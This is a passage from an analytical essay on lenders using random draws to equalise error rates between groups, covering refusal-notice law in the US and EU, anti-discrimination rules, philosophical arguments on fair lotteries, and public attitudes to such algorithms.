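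The closest rule in the commentary concerns applicants whose scores fall into a "gray band", where the lender neither approves nor refuses them on the score alone. If an employee then reviews the file and refuses the loan, the notice must give reasons from both stages. A draw also decides cases that the score leaves open, although nobody reviews the file. By analogy, the notice would name the factors that kept the applicant below the upper threshold and explain that the lender then drew lots. No court appears to have decided whether such a notice would be adequate, or whether losing a draw can be a principal reason for refusal.

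One method the commentary accepts for choosing those factors is to compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the minimum passing score. But for the applicant who scored 49.5, that minimum could be 25, where a loan becomes possible, or 50, where it becomes certain. Compared with people who scored 25, this applicant might have few weaknesses to list, so only the comparison with 50 is likely to produce useful reasons.

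Two recent policy changes have left these duties in place. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. The documents included a circular on refusal notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. Lenders therefore have less official advice on how to explain an unusual system, but the regulation and its commentary still apply. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the withdrawal notice did not dispute any document's content.

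In April 2026 the CFPB also amended Regulation B. The official abstract of *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists changes to the rules on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special purpose credit programs, but not to those on notices of refusal.

### Explanations under EU law

In the leading EU case, C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires in such cases. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Simply handing over an algorithm is not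 enough, but it may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

"You lost a draw" would probably fail this test, because it does not mention the person's data. A fuller explanation could describe the score and the data behind it, the limits of the random band, the chance of approval and the result of the draw. If the lender also used the person's group to choose the band, the explanation would have to include that, because it is part of the procedure the lender actually applied.

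If the lender kept the number it drew, it can easily explain what would have changed the result. For example, a white applicant with a score of 40 has a 47% chance of a loan under the linear curve for the credit data. If the lender draws 0.60, it refuses the loan. The chance reaches 60% at a score of about 43, so the lender can tell the applicant that 43 would have been enough in this draw. Under fixed randomisation, an applicant in the random band who lost the draw would have needed to reach the upper threshold.

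Hashing the whole application makes such an explanation unreliable, because changing any detail, even an irrelevant one, could also change the random number. Hashing a permanent identifier avoids the problem. The Court's ruling did not concern a random decision, and no court appears to have applied it to one.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers many of the uses that the Act classes as high-risk, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* includes credit among the high-risk uses. Under Article 86, the lender would probably have to explain both the model's score and the draw, even if a simple program outside the model made the draw.

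It is less clear when people can rely on this right. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the obligations for this class of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lawyers could dispute whether the delay covers Article 86, because it gives a right to individuals and is separate from the main requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little to the GDPR for people refused credit.

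### Whether lenders may use group membership

A lender's rule can be unlawful even if the lender explains it clearly. The standard notice in Regulation B lists the grounds on which ECOA forbids discrimination, including race, colour, religion, national origin, sex and marital status. Under the fixed rules for the 2003 credit data, an Asian applicant with a score of 30 has no chance of a loan, but applicants of other races with the same score can get one. On an ordinary reading, ECOA prohibits this difference because it is based on race, even though its purpose is to equalise error rates.

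If race determined which thresholds applied, an accurate refusal notice to the Asian applicant might also have to list race as a factor, which would amount to admitting a violation. Many lenders could not apply the rule anyway, because Regulation B limits the collection of protected information, according to the overview in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

The prohibition is stricter for some characteristics than for others. The commentary allows lenders to state in notices that ECOA permits them to consider age in certain credit scoring systems, so thresholds based on age might be easier to defend.

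Special purpose credit programs, which let lenders offer credit to groups that have particular difficulty getting it, were the most obvious possible exception for race and sex. The April 2026 rule stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility for them, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) explains. Even before this change, a program for one disadvantaged group would have been a poor fit for a rule that sets every applicant's threshold by race.

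The same rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that had a discriminatory effect and no adequate justification, even without intending to discriminate. The test gave lenders a legal reason to look for gaps between groups, though it did not require equal error rates. The CFPB now interprets ECOA as covering only intentional discrimination. The Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on effects, so mortgage lenders keep some legal incentive to look for gaps.

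Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair housing and community groups and two private companies sued in Washington, DC, in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), they argue that the Act's phrase "on the basis of" covers effects as well as intentions. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will run until 12 January 2027 and expects the losing side to appeal. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organisations filed the second case in October.

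Neither case is about thresholds that differ by race. If the challengers win, the effects test may return and lenders may regain some freedom to design special programs. But a lender that set every applicant's threshold by race would still be treating applicants differently on a prohibited ground. No court appears to have considered whether equalising error rates could justify this.

In the EU, the same rule risks being direct discrimination, as Fairlearn's developers warn. The GDPR also restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The July 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, but measuring gaps between groups is different from using each applicant's ethnicity to decide on a loan. A lender could try to defend group thresholds as positive action for a disadvantaged group. That defence would be hard to sustain for a random band, which can lower the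 chances of strong applicants in one group without helping anyone in another.

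## Whether a random refusal can be fair

A random refusal is easiest to defend when people have equally good claims to something and there isn't enough for all of them. Fixed randomisation in lending usually meets neither condition. People in the random band have very different chances of repaying, and the lender refuses some of them to match another group's error rates, even if it has money left to lend. Doubts about the score's accuracy can justify some randomness, but they mostly support giving people with higher scores a better chance of a loan.

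### Equal and unequal claims

The philosopher John Broome made an influential case for lotteries in his 1990 essay "Fairness". In Broome's account, people have a claim to something if fairness requires that they get it, for example because they need it or deserve it. When two patients have equal claims to the same kidney, a doctor who just picks one overrides the other's claim. Tossing a coin gives both a chance, which Broome considers the next best thing to getting the kidney. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) apply this argument to decisions that rely on predictions, in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*.

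Broome extends the argument to unequal claims. If equal claims deserve equal chances, he finds it implausible that a slightly weaker claim deserves no chance at all. He therefore favours a weighted lottery, from which Jain and colleagues derive two conditions:

- people with stronger claims have a greater chance,
- everyone with a claim has some chance.

An unweighted lottery violates the first condition. If the probability of repaying measures the strength of someone's claim to a loan, fixed randomisation violates both conditions. In group A of the five-band example, band 4 has no better chance of a loan than band 2, and band 1 has no chance, although 17% of its members would repay.

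Measuring claims by the probability of repaying is open to dispute, because that probability matters mainly to the lender. A poor applicant who needs a loan for urgent repairs may have a stronger claim than a richer one with a better score. Some critics reject Broome's theory because nobody can calculate how strong claims are. Jain and colleagues reply that any other basis for sharing out a scarce good raises the same difficulty.

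The second condition can also lead to troubling results. Suppose one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the kidney and the other a 1% chance. A weighted lottery would occasionally give the kidney to the second patient, and Jain and colleagues cite the philosopher Brad Hooker's objection that this would be very unfair. They respond with a partial lottery, which guarantees places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among people near the cut-off. In their simulations, giving half the places to the highest-ranked people and drawing lots for the rest lowered the expected share of successful choices by less than 5 percentage points.

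It is harder to say whether lending involves a scarce good that lots could allocate. In Broome's account, people's claims to a good are comparative, and they compete only when there is not enough for everyone who has a claim. Jain and colleagues therefore oppose random outcomes in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant separately. Their argument counts against the random high-risk labels that Small and colleagues calculated from COMPAS data.

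Loans are more like kidneys when a lender has a fixed budget, but many lenders can approve everyone who passes their threshold. In group A, the shortage comes from the fairness target, which lets the lender approve only 300 of the 500 repayers. A lottery might be a fair way to allocate those refusals, but that does not show that the lender should make them.

### What an uncertain score justifies

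Jain and colleagues also argue that a strict ranking overstates what a decision maker knows. The recorded facts may leave out something important, or the model may have been trained on few similar people. In one US census dataset, 95% of people have a combination of recorded features that occurs among both high and low earners. If the decision maker always follows the ranking, someone the model ranks too low will lose every time.

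They tested this idea on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, imagining that an agency could help a quarter of the people and wanted to reach those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. They trained 11 models on different samples of the data. People whom every model placed in the top quarter were guaranteed help. People whom only some models placed there entered a lottery, each with a weight equal to the share of models that did so.

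With random forests, Jain and colleagues allocated 32% of the places by lottery, drawing lots where the models disagreed. Among the people selected, 64.1% stayed unemployed for a year or more, compared with 64.3% under a strict ranking. When they instead drew lots for the same share of places among people near the cut-off, 63.7% did. Drawing lots where the models disagreed therefore reduced accuracy less than drawing lots near the cut-off.

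The strict ranking still did slightly better in this test, which measured what actually happened to people, although Jain and colleagues suggest that such losses may be illusory because the predictions are uncertain. The loss was small partly because the predictions were weak: 44% of people in the data stayed unemployed that long, so even the strict ranking improved on a random choice by only about 20 percentage points. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a decision maker who trusts a full statistical model never needs a draw to get the best expected result. Uncertainty can make the loss from a draw small, but the reason to hold one has to be fairness or distrust of the model.

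In the five-band example, the lender cannot know which individuals will repay, but it knows that repayment rates differ between bands. The rates in bands 2 and 4 differ by 43 percentage points, and those in bands 2 and 3 by 16 points. If the figures come from a sample of past borrowers as large as the group in the example, the 95% margins of error for these differences are about 10 and 11 points respectively. Equal chances make sense within a band, where the lender cannot tell people apart, but not across bands 2 to 4.

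Singh and colleagues' principle ties how often a policy favours someone to how likely that person is to be better, which gives a rough idea of how much randomness is reasonable. If merit means repaying, someone in band 2 is better than someone in band 4 only if the person in band 2 would repay and the person in band 4 would default. The probability of this is 0.29 × 0.29, or 8%, so the lender should favour the person in band 2 at most 8% of the time. Under fixed randomisation with separate draws, it does so 22% of the time.

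The next table shows what happens if chances are proportional to repayment rates instead. Every version approves 400 people on average.

| Score band | Share who would repay | Fixed randomisation | Proportional in bands 2 to 4 | Proportional for everyone | Mixture that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 72% | 93% |
| 4 | 71% | 33% | 48% | 57% | 50% |
| 3 | 44% | 33% | 30% | 36% | 31% |
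| 2 | 29% | 33% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| 1 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Repayers approved | | 300 | 310 | 271 | 300 |
| Defaulters approved | | 100 | 90 | 129 | 100 |

Proportional chances within the old band sort people too accurately for equalised odds, and proportional chances for everyone don't sort them accurately enough. The last column combines the two, with about three quarters of the weight on the first. It satisfies equalised odds and both of Jain and colleagues' conditions, and the probability that someone in band 2 gets a loan while someone in band 4 doesn't falls to 10%. But Hooker's objection applies to the about 18 people the lender now refuses in band 5, of whom 16 would repay, and to the about 10 loans it now makes in band 1, of which 8 default.

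### When every lender uses the same score

A single refusal does less harm if the applicant can succeed elsewhere. Jain and colleagues worry about people whom every decision maker turns down because the decision makers rely on similar predictions. They report that over 60% of the 100 largest US companies use the same hiring software vendor. In one simulation with more than two decision makers, the share of people whom everyone refused fell by more than 20% under a partial lottery, while the expected share of successful choices fell by 2%.

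The same could happen in credit. If several lenders use the same score and threshold, someone just below the threshold gets no loan from any of them and has fewer opportunities to build a record of repayment. If each lender drew separately, that person would have several chances. But each lender's error rates would then be a poor measure of overall access to credit, because people who apply to several lenders are more likely to get at least one loan. As with repeated applications to one lender, group A's overall error rates would move away from group B's.

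Randomness can also help lenders learn, because a lender that always refuses people with low scores never finds out which of them would have repaid. Under fixed randomisation, though, the lender makes the additional loans to weaker applicants in group A, whose repayment it already predicts well. Group B keeps its single threshold, so the lender learns nothing new about the people it refuses in that group.

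### Refusals that help nobody

The main objection is that the lender already knows enough to treat group A better. Under fixed randomisation, the lender refuses 83 repayers in band 4 whom it could have approved, and these refusals do not lead to any additional loans for group B.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise this kind of levelling down across the field. They object to treating fairness only as reducing gaps between groups while preserving accuracy, because a method can close a gap by making people worse off. Instead, they propose minimum rates that every group must reach.

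Suppose the minimum true positive rate is 0.60 and the highest acceptable false positive rate is 0.20. Both groups already meet these limits if group A keeps its threshold at band 4, so the lender has no reason to randomise any decisions. Compared with fixed randomisation, the lender makes 50 more good loans and 25 fewer bad ones. However, these limits do not help group B. Raising the minimum true positive rate to 0.70 would require the lender to approve more of group B's good borrowers, but to do so it would have to accept more defaults in that group or find a better score.

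Broome's theory does not by itself rule out levelling down. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly* (2017), quotes him as saying that when candidates have equal claims, fairness is perfect if they all get the same amount, even nothing. On this view, fairness concerns only how people fare relative to one another, and any duty to satisfy their claims comes from something other than fairness.

But Broome (1998) argues in *Kamm on fairness* that the greater good can override fairness. If we can save either one person or five, he thinks tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but he argues that we should save the five without tossing it. A lender could likewise accept that unequal error rates are unfair and still conclude that equalising them is not worth 75 more mistakes in group A.

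An egalitarian can reply that the refusals help group B if the two groups compete. When families from both groups bid for the same houses, fewer mortgages for group A may give group B's buyers a better chance. This depends on the market, and it is a weak defence of fixed randomisation in particular. The lender approves 425 people in group A with the threshold at band 4 and 400 under the random rule, so group B's buyers would face only slightly less competition.

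### Whether the pressure leads to better scores

The other reply to the levelling-down objection is that the loss is temporary, because it gives the lender an incentive, described by Hardt and colleagues, to improve the score it uses. If the lender does so, it makes more accurate decisions about group B and no longer needs a random draw for group A.

This is a prediction about how lenders behave, and Hardt and colleagues do not test it. They calculate profits from a fixed set of scores, so their results show that equalised odds is expensive but not that lenders respond by collecting better data. A lender might instead accept the lower profits, leave the market or press for a looser requirement. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider whether levelling down might force companies to build better models, but point out that making one group worse off does not by itself improve a model.

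A good study would compare similar lenders with and without the requirement, and check whether those subject to it spent more on data about the worse-predicted group and whether their scores for that group became more accurate. None of the research discussed so far has done this. Until someone does, we know that the 83 repayers refused in band 4 are harmed, but not whether the requirement brings any benefit, which may in any case go to other people.

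There may also be a way to create the incentive with fewer drawbacks. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) proposes using all the information available about every applicant and collecting more to identify qualified members of groups with lower average prospects. Better information can raise the decision maker's own return, which can create an incentive to admit more applicants. The paper also warns that leaving out data can widen gaps in error rates by making predictions more uncertain.

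Lenders' incentive to collect better data is weakest for small groups, because the data may not bring in enough profit to cover its cost. Yet these are the groups for which Hardt and colleagues' argument is strongest. A regulator could try to get the benefit without the random refusals by requiring lenders to invest in better data about these groups.

### Whether the order of the scores deserves protection

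The complaint about inversions assumes that the person with the higher score has the better case. The theorem of Goethals and colleagues described earlier shows that separate group thresholds are enough to make the best fair decisions exactly when that assumption holds within each group.

In their example, which uses income, women and men with the same education are equally capable, but bias makes women's scores 10% too low. A single threshold of 0.5 then accepts men whose probability without the bias would be above 0.5, but accepts women only if theirs would be above about 0.56. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.45 removes the difference. The bias does not change how women rank relative to each other, so a random draw would only make the decisions worse.

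The position is different if bias affects some members of a group more than others. Suppose 40 people in band 2 have low scores only because their credit histories are short, and would repay about as often as people in band 4. Separate thresholds for groups A and B would not correct this, because any threshold that admits band 2 admits everyone in it. Any rule that preserves the order of the scores still ranks these 40 people below those in band 4.

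Randomness can reduce the effect of the mistake, though it does not correct it either. Under fixed randomisation these 40 people have a 33% chance of a loan, compared with 20% under the mixture in the table. A lender that seriously doubts its ranking therefore has some reason to make chances rise more slowly with score. If it can identify the people whose scores are too low, it should raise their scores instead, which would give them band 4's 50% chance under the mixture.

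The theorem has two limits. It assumes that bias is the only fault in the score, whereas real scores also contain noise and errors of the kind that worry Jain and colleagues. Repayment records also do not directly give the fair probability, because they may reflect the bias themselves. For example, if people from poor families default more often because they have no savings to fall back on, someone has to decide whether a fair score should count that against them, and past repayment data cannot settle that question.

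### Whether group and individual fairness really conflict

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that disputes like this one explain most of the supposed conflict between treating groups equally and treating similar people alike. Both ideas can express the same two principles, consistency and egalitarianism. Consistency means treating like cases alike, and egalitarianism, in one common form, holds that people should not be worse off because of circumstances beyond their control.

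In Binns's example, a college finds that applicants from group A face obstacles that lower their admissions test scores by 100 points on average. The college could equalise outcomes between the groups, or it could apply a form of individual fairness by treating an applicant from group A with 1,500 points as similar to one from group B with 1,600. Both responses rest on the same judgement about the obstacles. If the college believed that the difference came from the applicants' own choices, it would have no such reason for either response.

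This is a good answer to someone who complains that a lender uses different thresholds for different groups, but not to the white applicant with a score of 49.5 who had the same chance of a loan as a white applicant with a score of 25. A judgement about disadvantages between groups does not explain why two members of the same group should be treated as equals when their risks of default are so different.

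The principles that Binns describes tend to support that applicant. Giving equal chances to people with very different risks is inconsistent unless the difference in risk is irrelevant or unfair to use. A draw also makes the result depend on luck, which luck egalitarians want to remove. They usually accept the results of a gamble that someone freely chose to take, but an applicant who needs a loan can avoid the draw only by giving up the loan.

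Binns also discusses individual justice, the idea that a decision maker should assess each person's case on its own merits. Any score falls short of this ideal, because it treats everyone with the same recorded features alike. Under this ideal, a person would replace the draw, reading the files and looking for facts that the score leaves out. But if that person improved the decisions in group A, group A's error rates would move further from group B's. The requirement of equal error rates would then rule out the fairer treatment unless group B's decisions improved too.

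### What the loser is owed

Even when a draw is justified, the lender has to explain the result to the people it refuses. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that people who lose out through a random process should have a reason to accept the result, and that this requires both equal chances beforehand and a result that could easily have gone the other way.

A lender could say this honestly to an applicant who lost a separate one-third draw. It would sound unconvincing to someone in band 1 with a 3% chance. It is less clear that the lender could say it honestly if it calculates the random number from a permanent identifier. The applicant's result is then fixed before they apply, once the lender has chosen the formula, although a different formula could have given a different result.

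The reason would still be incomplete for the person with a score of 49.5, who could accept that the draw was honest but ask why a better record did not give them a better chance. In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders argues that lotteries are fair because they give an equal chance to people with equal claims. When claims are equal, there is no appropriate way to select between them, and a lottery keeps out unjust influences such as the ability to pay.

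A draw protects applicants from favouritism by an official. Jain and colleagues prefer it to relying on the inconsistency of human decisions, because social biases often concentrate bad decisions on marginalised people. But the lender can also prevent favouritism by applying a threshold to the score, so this advantage does not justify ignoring differences in risk.

### What people think

The most direct evidence on attitudes to lotteries comes from research funding. According to Goldberg and colleagues, two surveys found that most scientists with doctorates supported some random selection in awarding grants. One was a 2020 survey by Liu and colleagues about the Health Research Council of New Zealand's lottery. Goldberg and colleagues also list other funders that have since adopted partial lotteries, including the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Austrian Science Fund.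 Adoption shows that these funders find lotteries workable, but rejected applicants may still consider them unfair.

Support can be lower when the stakes are more personal. Saunders reports considerable public outcry when Brighton and Hove, in England, began to allocate school places by lottery. A lottery is easier to justify in that case than for most loans, because families were competing for a limited number of places.

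Most research on attitudes to algorithms concerns how algorithms should treat groups. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with a total of 1,193 participants, one about choosing job applicants to interview and one about releasing defendants on bail. Each participant read about an algorithm that scored people. Depending on the version, the algorithm treated similar people equally regardless of group, favoured historically marginalised groups, or favoured historically privileged ones. A control version left out how the algorithm treated groups.

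Participants of all political leanings and identities liked equal treatment and disliked favouring the privileged. They disagreed about favouring marginalised groups:

| Decision | Rated it as positively as equal treatment | Rated it as negatively as favouring the privileged |
|---|---|---|
| Job interviews | Liberals | Conservatives |
| Bail | Members of racial minorities | Members of the dominant racial group |

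Lima and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Some participants first read that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust to certain groups, but reading this had no effect on their opinion of an algorithm that favoured those groups. A lender that adjusts its thresholds by group should therefore not expect an explanation of past injustice to persuade everyone.

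The experiments did not test equal error rates or random draws. An algorithm that favours a marginalised group also differs from fixed randomisation, which may make one group worse off without helping another. Lima and colleagues cite earlier studies with more encouraging results for equalised odds. In one, people preferred algorithms for predicting child maltreatment that equalised both true and false positive rates. In another, people preferred bail algorithms that equalised false positive rates. For loans, earlier studies found that people preferred decisions that take account of each applicant's repayment rate.

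These preferences fit chances that rise with score better than flat ones. But people may like equal error rates less once they learn that equalising them means rejecting some strong applicants by lottery. No participant in these studies was asked about such rejections.

Opinions about grant lotteries are a poor guide to what borrowers would accept. Funders have a fixed budget, and many use lotteries to decide between proposals that reviewers cannot separate. At the Swiss National Science Foundation, an average of 6% of proposals entered the draw, whereas fixed randomisation puts 45% of group A into one, even though repayment rates within that 45% differ widely. Scientists may also know from experience how much reviewers disagree, while a borrower who has worked to improve a credit score has reason to expect it to count. Grant lotteries are an even worse comparison for bail, because a defendant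 who loses the draw could go to jail and, in Jain and colleagues' view, should never have been competing with other defendants.
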